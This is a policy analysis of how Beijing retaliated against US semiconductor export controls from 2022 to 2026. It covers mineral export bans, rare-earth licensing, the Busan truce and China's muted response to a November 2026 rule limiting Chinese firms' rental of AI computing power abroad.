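On 3 July 2023 MOFCOM announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Chipmakers use both metals, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply of each. Washington had issued no new chip rule that week, but the Netherlands and Japan had announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March. MOFCOM cited national security and named no country. Time described the licences as a warning shot and reported that several chip companies expected no material effect on their business.

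The licence requirement looked neutral on paper, but it worked as an embargo on the United States and the Netherlands, two of the countries restricting chip technology. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a study for the Swedish National China Centre, used Chinese customs data and found that exports of both metals to these two countries stopped as soon as the rules took effect. They had not resumed by October 2025, while shipments to Japan and Germany resumed within a few months. The Netherlands, home of ASML, had been the largest buyer of raw gallium.

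Three days after BIS tightened its rules on 17 October 2023, China announced export licences for graphite, the main material in battery anodes. The licences did much less harm, and exports of most graphite products recovered within months, some to above their earlier level. Wachtmeister thinks Beijing may partly have been warning the European Union, which was investigating subsidies for Chinese electric cars.

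In December 2023 China banned exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets. In August 2024 it announced that exporters would need licences for antimony, a metal used in ammunition and night-vision equipment, and antimony exports to the United States then stopped. Neither measure closely followed a new US chip rule.

The clearest case of Chinese retaliation for chip restrictions came in December 2024. On 2 December, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published new export controls on memory chips and chipmaking equipment. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and "superhard" materials such as synthetic diamond. It also promised stricter reviews of graphite exports and banned the export of all dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, to American military users. Carnegie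 Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) identifies the minerals ban as China's first outright ban on critical mineral exports to the United States.

The ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States had little direct effect on trade, since China had shipped none there that year anyway (Fortune, 2024). The more important change was that the ban also applied to third countries. A Japanese trader who resold Chinese gallium to an American buyer would now be breaking Chinese law, just as a foreign company can break US law by passing on American chips. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* interpreted this as an attempt to dissuade US partners from copying Washington's controls. It was unclear whether China could enforce the rule, and Carnegie thought traders had probably already been rerouting minerals to avoid the earlier licensing requirements. Wachtmeister cites a US Geological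 Survey estimate that a complete halt in Chinese exports of both minerals would reduce American GDP by about $3.1 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent, though a shortage could delay particular weapons.

### Nvidia and the company blacklist

On 9 December 2024, a week after the same BIS package, China's competition regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia's acquisition of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator had approved the deal years before, with conditions. Medeiros and Polk report that Chinese commentators accused Nvidia of breaking a promise to keep supplying AI processors to China. If that was the charge, Nvidia had broken the promise because US law forbade it to supply them. They also note that this was the first time the regulator had used a completed merger against a US company, so any old deal might now be open to attack.

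The regulator kept the case open for months and announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia on 15 September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid. After the truce that autumn, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

MOFCOM can also ban companies from trading with or investing in China by adding them to its Unreliable Entity List, China's counterpart to the US Entity List. It added 21 American defence contractors in three batches in January 2025. The official reason was arms sales to Taiwan, but Medeiros and Polk attribute the listings to Biden's late technology controls, including those on AI chips. That is plausible for the two later batches, but the first came out on 2 January, eleven days before the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The listings were mostly symbolic, because American law already bars such companies from selling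 weapons to China.

### Rare earths and tariffs in spring 2025

China's most effective countermeasure up to then began as a response to tariffs, not chip restrictions. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced an extra 34% tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later China matched it and required export licences for seven rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets in cars, weapons and electronics. China refines about 91% of the world's supply. Its magnet exports fell by 73% in May, before recovering over the summer.

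The two governments agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut their tariffs, and China agreed to suspend or cancel its other countermeasures. But China remained slow to approve rare-earth exports. At the end of May, Washington told the leading suppliers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers, and restricted ethane and aircraft parts. Foreign media reported that Washington was trying to speed up the rare-earth shipments, so this chip restriction was itself retaliation for the Chinese delays.

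In talks in London on 9 and 10 June, China agreed to approve qualified applications and the US agreed to withdraw the new restrictions, as it did for chip-design software on 3 July. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing who advises MOFCOM, thinks this was probably the first time Washington had made any concession in response to China's complaints about export controls (translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*). If he is right, Beijing had learned that it could use rare earths to get the US to relax controls that US officials had always described as non-negotiable.

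### From the Affiliates Rule to the Busan truce

On 12 September 2025, just before the Madrid talks, BIS put 23 more Chinese companies on the Entity List, 13 of them in the chip industry. A day later China opened two trade investigations, one into the pricing of American analog chips and the other into whether US chip measures discriminate against China.

BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 29 September, two weeks after the Madrid talks. It extended the restrictions on listed companies to any business in which they held at least 50%, alone or combined. Until then, BIS had listed a little over 1,100 entities in mainland China. The rule brought in 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Du and Jia's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal*. The rule took effect immediately, so some exporters stopped trading with customers whose ownership they could not establish.

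The next day the Dutch government froze control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Chinese officials treated the case as proof that the new rule was already hurting Chinese owners abroad, according to Trivium China (2025).

MOFCOM replied on 9 October with seven announcements. They covered five more rare earths, rare-earth equipment and technology, superhard materials, lithium batteries and graphite anodes. In the same announcements, MOFCOM blacklisted 14 foreign entities, including TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them.

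Announcement No. 61 went furthest. It required foreign companies to get Chinese permission to export certain products made outside China if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of a product's value. A $50,000 component containing $50 worth of those materials would meet that threshold. The rule also covered products made with Chinese rare-earth technology, and it had its own 50% ownership test. The December 2024 ban had applied abroad only to the resale of Chinese materials, but Announcement No. 61 also covered finished foreign goods. Geopolitechs reported that ASML was preparing for disruption.

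Cui calls all this reciprocal and restrained. He says China controls about 900 items and the US more than 3,000, and that China had restricted only 82 foreign entities by name. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations saw an escalation. He compared it to the US requiring a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of a chip made with American technology. Doshi is more convincing about reach, because Cui counts entries on lists, and a single entry for rare earths can affect a large share of modern machinery. But Cui is right that Beijing borrowed nearly all its methods from Washington.

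On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and export controls on critical software from 1 November. Beijing defended its rules and promised licences for civilian uses (Caixin Global, 2025). It also imposed port fees on American ships to match new US fees on Chinese ones, but did not raise its own tariffs.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a one-year truce. They published no joint text, but the two governments' accounts were generally consistent, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November. China suspended the October controls and the mineral ban of December 2024. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of that ban by two months, according to the US broadcaster VOA. China kept its licence requirements for gallium, germanium and antimony,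 and its ban on sales to the American military.

In the Busan deal, the United States kept its December 2024 chip and equipment controls, while China suspended its main retaliation against them. China had just shown how much pressure it could exert, so if it had found those controls intolerable, it would have had good reason to hold out for their removal.

### The countermeasures of 2026

In June 2026 China put two American mining companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, on its export blacklist, two weeks after the Pentagon updated its list of Chinese military companies. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, described this as typical tit-for-tat.

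A bigger set of countermeasures followed on 5 August. MOFCOM tightened reviews of drone parts going to the United States, blacklisted an American testing company and six organisations involved in US forced-labour sanctions, and opened its first foreign-trade security investigation, into imported printers and copiers (Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026)). The ministry attributed the package to actions by the US telecoms regulator, which had restricted Chinese drones, routers and other equipment, and the Department of Homeland Security, which had listed more than 40 Chinese entities over forced labour on 31 July, a day after a call between the two countries' trade negotiators. MOFCOM described its countermeasures as "generally restrained" (Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained*).

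Neither round answered a chip restriction.

### What each side paid

| US step | Chinese step | Days | Cost to the US side | Cost to China | Later reversed? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022: first chip controls | 12 Dec 2022: WTO complaint | 66 | Negligible | Negligible | Nothing to reverse | CSIS |
| Same | 31 Mar 2023: Micron review; ban on 21 May | 175 to the review | Part of $3.3 billion in yearly sales | Fewer memory suppliers | Apparently not | CSIS |
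| Same, plus Dutch and Japanese controls | 3 Jul 2023: gallium and germanium licences | 269 from the US step | Direct supply ended | Lost exports | No | Wachtmeister |
| Same | 16 Aug 2023: Intel–Tower deal lapses | 313 | Setback for Intel | Small | No | Medeiros and Polk |
| 17 Oct 2023: tighter chip rules | 20 Oct 2023: graphite licences | 3 | Small at first | Small | No | Wachtmeister |
| 2 Dec 2024: memory and equipment rules | 3 Dec 2024: mineral ban | 1 | Small at first; rerouting riskier | Few direct sales left to lose | Suspended after Busan, except for military users | Carnegie Endowment |
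| Same | 9 Dec 2024: Nvidia investigation | 7 | Legal uncertainty | Risk of deterring investors | White House said China would end it | Medeiros and Polk |
| 2 Apr 2025: tariffs | 4 Apr 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 | Sharp but brief magnet shortage | Lost exports, mostly brief | Approvals speeded up from June | Wachtmeister |
| 12 Sep 2025: 23 companies listed | 13 Sep 2025: two chip investigations | 1 | Threat of duties | Small | White House said China would end them | Geopolitechs |
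| 29 Sep 2025: Affiliates Rule | 9 Oct 2025: rare-earth and battery controls | 10 | Threat to supplies worldwide | Threat of a 100% tariff; alarm in third countries | Suspended after Busan | Geopolitechs |

The second test for a major provocation is whether China retaliated at real cost to itself. Its mineral exporters certainly lost business. Wachtmeister compared average monthly exports before and after the controls, up to October 2025. The volume of raw gallium fell by 66% and the value per kilogram by 19%, so revenue fell by about 72% (0.34 × 0.81 ≈ 0.28). For antimony metal, the value per kilogram more than doubled but the volume fell by 94%, so revenue fell by about 86%.

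These are small markets, however, and other Chinese companies gained. The European price of gallium rose by as much as 365% while the Chinese price rose far less, so factories in China could buy it more cheaply than their foreign competitors. Wachtmeister suggests that Beijing may also have wanted to keep processing at home and slow Western rearmament, regardless of US chip restrictions. The Micron ban also served an existing policy, since the government was already urging companies to buy Chinese products. Most of the countermeasures up to 2024 therefore pass the test only weakly.

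Beijing's retaliation in October 2025 was different because it carried a large risk. Beijing applied its rules to every country, which gave Europe and Japan a reason to side with Washington, and it risked a tariff that could have shut much of Chinese industry out of the American market. The risk lasted three weeks and did Beijing little harm in the end. Most of the rules were set to take effect after the planned Trump–Xi meeting, and Beijing then suspended them.

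### Why the reply to October 2022 looked mild

CSIS argues that China's real response to the 2022 US chip restrictions began in 2018, too early for anyone to recognise it as one. In April of that year, the United States cut off American supplies to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had violated US sanctions on Iran and then the terms of its settlement. ZTE could not build its products without American chips and was close to bankruptcy within months. Trump relented after Xi personally asked him to.

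The state's response started that summer. An official science newspaper published a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreigners, and Chinese companies began stockpiling far more chips and machines than they needed at the time. By 2020 the government had made self-reliance in semiconductors a security priority. A US official told CSIS, about the period before October 2022, "On a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven." On this view, Beijing could do little more at home and saw retaliation mainly as a way to deter the next US step.

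The evidence from before 2022 is good, but the argument is convenient for Washington because it implies that the controls did not make China more determined to build its own chips. It also does not explain why Beijing did not retaliate as well.

One reason is that Beijing had few tools. According to Medeiros and Polk, when Washington listed Huawei in 2019, China had no legal means of doing the same to an American company. It created the Unreliable Entity List two weeks later but did not put a company on it until February 2023. A lack of legal tools can't be the whole explanation, because the gallium licence requirements of July 2023 rested on an export control law in force since December 2020. Beijing may have lacked information more than legal authority. Carnegie thinks officials used the early licences to find out who was buying which minerals and what a cut-off would do. Trivium China's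 *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs* points to similar preparation in November 2023, when rare earth exporters had to start reporting every shipment.

Beijing also had more to lose in 2022. According to Time, the Biden administration believed that China could hurt the United States only by hurting itself more, because Chinese companies still needed American chips and machines and had no substitutes for many of them. The mild response is therefore poor evidence of how angry Beijing was, and probably better reflects what it could do without harming its own industry.

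### Separating chips from tariffs

Since spring 2025, Washington and Beijing have argued about tariffs and export controls in the same talks. Wachtmeister has made the most systematic attempt to separate China's responses to the two. He puts US and Chinese measures on one timeline and concludes that China's mineral controls of 2023 and 2024 mainly responded to technology restrictions, while those of 2025 mainly responded to tariffs. He can distinguish them because Biden left most tariffs unchanged, although he raised some in 2024, including those on electric cars.

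Luck and Gray, in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, support the first half of this. In four case studies from August 2020 to February 2025, they find that Chinese export controls followed US chip measures and company listings, often within days, and that China became more willing to strengthen its controls once Trump imposed across-the-board tariffs. Both studies infer motives from dates, and with so few episodes, one or two coincidences could skew their conclusions. Trump was also threatening tariffs in December 2024, before he took office, so those threats may also have influenced China's response in even the clearest chip case.

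China announced its rare-earth licensing requirements on 4 April 2025, five days before Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, so the H20 restriction can't have caused them. Combs (2025), in testimony to a US congressional commission, gives a better reason. China sells more to the United States than it buys, so equal tariffs hurt China more, and Beijing used rare earths to make up the difference. After 9 April, China matched the American tariff increases almost point for point, which leaves little retaliation that the H20 restriction could explain.

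The cause of Beijing's October 2025 retaliation is harder to identify. Egmont Institute's *Hall of Mirrors* stresses that the Affiliates Rule arrived together with new US port fees on Chinese ships. Wachtmeister attributes the episode to the tariff war, but Trump's tariff threat came after China's announcements, which look unprovoked in Wachtmeister's timeline because it omits the Affiliates Rule. The form of China's response suggests that export controls were the main cause. Beijing matched the port fees with its own and answered the Affiliates Rule with an export control that contained a 50% rule like the American one. At Busan, the two governments then suspended both export controls. But the Affiliates Rule applied to listed companies in every industry, so the episode shows how Beijing reacts to a sweeping export control and is only partial evidence of how it reacts to a chip restriction.

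### What makes Beijing retaliate harder

The scope of a US restriction explains little about Beijing's response over the whole period. The October 2022 controls were the most damaging, by CSIS's account, but drew the slowest response. The AI Diffusion Rule covered most of the world and drew, at most, some symbolic blacklistings. Scope explains more within a short period, when China's means of retaliation were roughly constant. In September 2025 Beijing responded to 23 new US listings with two investigations, and then to a rule covering thousands of companies with the rare-earth controls.

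Chinese officials prefer to talk about broken promises. Wang Wentao, the commerce minister, blamed the October crisis on restrictions that Washington introduced after the Madrid talks (WTO Center's *China blames US for trade tensions, warns against decoupling* (2025)). He had some grounds for this. Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50% Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule”* cites reports that the White House had told the Commerce Department to hold back new measures during the negotiations. The same complaint applies to the guidance on Huawei's chips, which came a day after the Geneva truce, and to the forced-labour listings of July 2026. But Cui reports that experts disagree about whether the two sides ever agreed to a standstill, formally or informally. Beijing also responded only with threats to the Huawei guidance, which had the worst timing, unless the slow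 rare-earth approvals that month were unannounced retaliation.

A US official told the Financial Times that China could not have written such complicated rules in two weeks and had used the Affiliates Rule as an excuse. Cui concedes the first point. China had been preparing to apply its export controls abroad for years, and the regulation that authorised Announcement No. 61 took effect in December 2024. So the Affiliates Rule may explain why Beijing acted in October, and probably why it included a 50% test, but not why the rest of the rules were ready.

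China's growing confidence in its minerals is a better explanation. Beijing first required export licences, then banned exports to one country, then set rules for foreign factories, and it took each step after seeing how the previous one had worked. Jon Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations said of the October 2025 rules that China had seen the effect of its spring controls and wanted a stronger position in the coming talks (Firstpost). The rules' late start dates fit his reading, since they gave Washington time to make an offer.

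Beijing's confidence made stronger retaliation possible but not automatic. In June 2026 it had more proven leverage than ever, yet it did no more than protest when Washington moved to close chip "loopholes". By then, Washington had loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200, and China had a truce to protect. Despite the truce, China retaliated in August, five days after the forced-labour listings.

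## How did Beijing react to the restrictions of November 2026?

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Shenzhen, BIS published a rule that limits how much AI computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Beijing was in a much better position to retaliate than in 2022, because its mineral controls had already forced Washington to negotiate once. Chinese officials protested on 17 November and threatened countermeasures. Xi then gave Trump an unusually warm welcome, and MOFCOM extended one of China's main concessions under the truce. By 1 December, MOFCOM had announced no countermeasure to the rule.

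### What the rule requires

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. BIS uses the headquarters of the ultimate parent, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

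The threshold equals the computing power of about 758 H100s, so TechCrunch's estimate of 750 is about right. Fewer are needed if the chips are faster, because BIS counts computing power. An operator can't stay under the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, since BIS adds together sites that share workloads.

The rule still applies after delivery, as National Law Review explains. If a Norwegian data centre buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later wants to rent half of them to a Chinese AI company, it would need permission from BIS, even though nobody is shipping anything. BIS also covers indirect customers, such as a non-Chinese company that trains models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers have to find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't tell them, BIS presumes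 that the suppliers knew about the restricted use.

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports on each transaction are filed. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if countries tolerate evasion.

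The rule is less severe than the protests against it might suggest. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule requires licences but bans nothing outright, and BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The rule requires no licence for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media apps show users. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, 90 days after the rule took effect on 19 November.

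Beijing has a fair case for calling the rule a new restriction, although Washington presents it as closing a loophole. BIS claims that an older control "has never been limited" to chips delivered to Chinese companies, and that it always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It invites anyone who understood the control differently to report their own violations. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law.

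### What China stood to lose

Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Since the licences for the five countries are meant to stop smuggling, the rule threatens both sources, which make up close to 40% of the projected total.

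China is unlikely to lose all of that. The estimate is a forecast, and some of the rented capacity will fall below the threshold, qualify for the recommender exemption, or get a licence. Chinese companies can also keep renting from data centres in the United States, where Washington can presumably monitor them more easily. The Business Times adds that the effect will depend on how thoroughly the US enforces the rule. On 17 November, shares in two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8% in response to the rule. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9% because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips.

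A less noticed part of the rule affects the chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Until November, a foundry such as TSMC could make a Chinese-designed chip without a licence if it established that the chip fell below the US performance limits. BIS now presumes that an advanced chip from an affected Chinese designer is a restricted AI chip, whatever the foundry finds. TSMC has told these customers that it will halt their orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below unless they have US licences, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). They can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips if the chips use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, but most leading AI chips are at 7 nanometres or smaller. BIS's list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and two Taiwanese companies, but no mainland Chinese companies.

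Samsung of South Korea also suspended some deliveries, and both manufacturers warned Chinese consumer electronics makers, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, citing the Financial Times. The news came out on 19 November, two days after Beijing's first protests. The Commerce Department will probably license ordinary smartphone chips, but the wait could delay production. If the delays last, Chinese phone makers, who have little to do with advanced AI, will have a reason to press Beijing for a response.

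### The protests of 17 November

The Foreign Ministry and MOFCOM responded the day after the rule came out. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He was answering a question at a regular briefing and used familiar phrases.

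MOFCOM was more threatening. It said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and that China "will take countermeasures" if the US insisted on going its own way, Global Times reported. This threat was stronger than the ministry's statement in December 2024, which promised only "necessary measures", but the ministry did less in November 2026. In 2024 it banned mineral exports to the United States a day after the statement.

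The threat was also vague. In the May 2025 dispute over Huawei's Ascend chips, MOFCOM named the law it would use and said which companies would be liable. This time it gave no target, law or date, and it didn't explain what "insist" meant. If the word is taken literally, Washington met the condition on 19 November by letting the rule take effect. But BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January and data centres have until February to get licences, so MOFCOM can claim for some time that Washington hasn't made its final decision.

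Both ministries accused Washington of going back on what the two leaders had agreed. No published agreement forbids new chip controls, but The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which the US held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. Earlier in November, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had complained to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that Chinese rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller quantities than promised. Each government could therefore believe that the other had broken the bargain first.

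### The meeting in Shenzhen

Xi met Trump on the tarmac when Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November. Xi had not met any other foreign leader at the airport since becoming president in 2013, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He was partly returning a courtesy, as Trump had done the same for him near Washington in September, but he would hardly have gone to the airport if he had wanted to show anger over the rule.

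Trump and Xi held their talks on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Trump didn't mention chips in his opening remarks, and Chinese officials left them out of their readout. By contrast, Xi had objected to US technology policy in all four of his conversations with Biden after October 2022, and all four Chinese readouts included his objections.

The closest Xi came in public to mentioning the restrictions was a remark that differences the two sides can't resolve for now should be managed constructively, so that they don't escalate. A Bloomberg report on NDTV calls this a veiled reference to the latest US measures. It may well have been, but the remark fits the unfinished tariff deal equally well. Xi may also have complained about chips in private. The White House had published no account of the talks when CNA and Bloomberg reported on them, so they couldn't check the Chinese version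 against it. If Xi did complain, his officials chose not to publicise it, which suggests that they cared more about the appearance of a good meeting.

Beijing also kept up its other business with Washington. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and, according to the Chinese account, to cooperate more on drug control and AI. MOFCOM said that a joint working group on agriculture would soon hold its first meeting.

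### Two more months without the mineral ban

A test of the threat came the following week. After the Busan truce, China had suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to end on 27 November. The ban had been China's clearest retaliation for a chip restriction, so reinstating it would have been the obvious reply to a new one. Beijing could have done so without an announcement by letting the suspension run out.

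On 24 November MOFCOM extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The extension was a deliberate step in Washington's favour and came eight days after the rule and seven days after the ministry threatened countermeasures.

The short extension is weak evidence that Beijing was angry about chips, even though the original suspension of the mineral ban had lasted a year. In September, well before the chip rule, the two governments had extended the trade truce by two months, from 10 November to 10 January. MOFCOM extended the suspension by the same period, which kept it roughly in step with the rest of the truce. The short extension does leave Beijing with a threat it can use again soon.

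### Tariffs, robots and a business warning

On 25 November, after an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that the rate could double to 40%. *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (AFP, in The Standard, 2026) quotes Greer as saying that the 20% rate is within what Beijing already understood it would have to accept. *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* (Reuters, in The Standard) also says the rate is within the limits of the truce.

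MOFCOM used harsher language about the chip rule than about a tariff that covers far more trade, probably because Beijing had expected the tariff and had not agreed to the chip rule. On 17 November, the ministry said that China *will* take countermeasures if the US persists with the chip rule. On 26 November, it said that it "firmly opposes" the tariffs and "reserves the right to take necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026). At the same briefing, the spokesman noted that Washington had exempted the goods covered by a pending deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, and asked for the deal to start soon.

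The tariff makes Beijing's later behaviour harder to interpret, because China may hold back out of fear of the tariff, or retaliate against the tariff rather than the chip curbs. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* predicts that the threat of a 40% rate will influence how China responds to the curbs. On 24 November, a US jury gave Beijing a further grievance by convicting Huawei of stealing trade secrets. Beijing condemned the verdict as suppression of Chinese companies.

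On 30 November China then announced export controls of its own, which would require companies to have licences from 29 December to export certain advanced legged and wheel-legged robots. This could look like the promised countermeasure, since the controls hurt a Chinese industry that earns money abroad. Unitree, a leading robot maker, gets more than 40% of its revenue from overseas, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026), and its shares fell by as much as 9.2%.

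However, the link between the robot controls and the chip rule is weak. MOFCOM cited national security and the robots' military uses. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes the controls as tit-for-tat for July's US restrictions on foreign robots. In the same report, Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, sees them as part of a systematic effort to control technologies in which Chinese companies play a key role. The controls apply to exports to every country and exempt most two-legged humanoids, according to AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*. Beijing's official reasons don't settle whether it was responding to the chip rule, because it also cited national security when it restricted gallium in 2023. But Beijing had publicly promised countermeasures to the chip rule,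 so it would gain little by taking one without saying so.

Hours after the robot announcement, three US agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. MOFCOM responded on 1 December with a long list of complaints. It called the chip rule an attempt to suppress China's AI development and also objected to more than 20 measures by the US telecoms regulator, Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and new limits on investment (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026)). The ministry told Washington to stop introducing such measures but didn't repeat its threat of countermeasures. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* also reports complaints but no new action.

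### Why Beijing has held back

One explanation is that Beijing doesn't regard the rule as a major provocation. Chinese companies can still apply for licences, and the government wants them to use Chinese chips anyway. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China plans to wean itself off the US within two to three years, and that the rule makes this plan more urgent but doesn't change it. But rented chips matter most during those years, while Chinese factories can't yet make enough chips. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, called the rule "the worst situation possible for China" and thought that export controls upset Beijing more than anything except perhaps Taiwan. MOFCOM also had little reason to threaten countermeasures two days before a summit it wanted to go well, unless it wanted Washington to change something.

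More likely, Beijing minds a great deal but wants to keep the truce. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told AFP that Xi has a strong incentive to keep relations stable until the Communist Party congress in October 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks that reimposing controls on rare earths would destroy the truce, and that Beijing should negotiate "night and day" before the next summit. A desire to keep the truce while objecting to the restrictions explains both the threat and the extension of 24 November that followed it. But it would also explain almost any restraint by Beijing, so testing it requires a case in which the truce no longer protects Washington.

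Such a case may come soon, so some analysts think Beijing is just waiting. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that China has prepared for the worst but would rather keep a low profile until Washington's next move. Several upcoming dates give China a chance to act.

| Date | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump is due to host Xi at the G20 summit in Miami | The Business Times |
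| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce ends, including tariff relief and China's pause on its rare-earth controls | The Straits Times |
| 19 January | Public comments on the chip rule close | National Law Review |
| 27 January | The suspension of the mineral ban ends | The Straits Times |
| 17 February | Data centres already serving Chinese companies need licences | National Law Review |

Beijing will know by 10 January whether Washington is prolonging its tariff relief, and can decide about the minerals seventeen days later. It can also see how BIS handles the first licence applications before the 90 days run out. It therefore loses little by waiting, apart from some credibility. If China renews everything in January without asking for changes to the rule, it probably cares less about the rule than about tariffs. If it asks for changes in return for minerals, it is treating the rule as something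 to bargain over.

Beijing may also be counting on Trump to restrain his own officials. BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the US government was divided over the rule. Trump has put off tougher chip limits, according to US media reports cited by CNA, and told Fox News that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China. He resigned earlier in November amid a scandal involving a former executive of a Singapore-based company under scrutiny over suspected chip smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump helped get him reinstated on 23 November,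 hours before MOFCOM extended its pause on the mineral ban.

"Trump is Xi's best option," Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg. If Beijing agrees, it has a good reason not to embarrass Trump, but it can't rely on him to block restrictions. He allowed the rule to be issued, and in Shenzhen he sat beside Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, whose agencies had helped draft the latest curbs. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to push for stricter chip controls from January. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, says that Beijing doesn't really know whom in Washington it can talk to.

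These explanations mostly support each other. Beijing can protect the truce partly because it trusts Trump more than his officials, and it can still keep its options open until January. Only the claim that Beijing doesn't much mind the restrictions conflicts with the rest, and it is also hard to reconcile with MOFCOM's threat.

Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, told CNA that controls on chipmaking equipment such as those in the MATCH Act would probably be "a pretty big red line". If he is right, Beijing may be saving its strongest retaliation for a measure that would stop Chinese factories from producing their own chips.

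### How the November rule does on the four tests

Xi did not publicly protest to Trump about the rule, so on the available evidence it fails the test of whether China's leader objected. That could change if a fuller account of the Shenzhen talks shows that he complained in private.

China has also taken no identifiable step against the rule that hurts its own interests. MOFCOM has threatened countermeasures but has not taken any that it links to chips, and the robot controls are better explained by something other than retaliation. This test remains undecided until at least late January, because Beijing has set a new date for restoring the mineral ban. In October 2025 it responded to the Affiliates Rule within ten days, but at that time it had no truce as extensive as the present one to lose.

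Beijing's continued cooperation is a clearer sign that it did not treat the November rule as a major provocation. When Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing cancelled or suspended eight sets of talks and forms of cooperation within three days. After the November rule, it held the summit as planned and agreed to further work on trade, drugs and AI. It could still withdraw from some of these talks, and would lose least by leaving those that Washington wants more than Beijing does.

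The fourth test, whether the damage outlasts a concession, can't be applied yet because Washington has not withdrawn or softened the rule. Trump's remark about selling Blackwell chips in a few years is too vague to count as a concession. The test can be applied if BIS starts to grant licences generously before 17 February, or if Trump trades the rule away in Miami.

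## Should Beijing accept the restrictions calmly?

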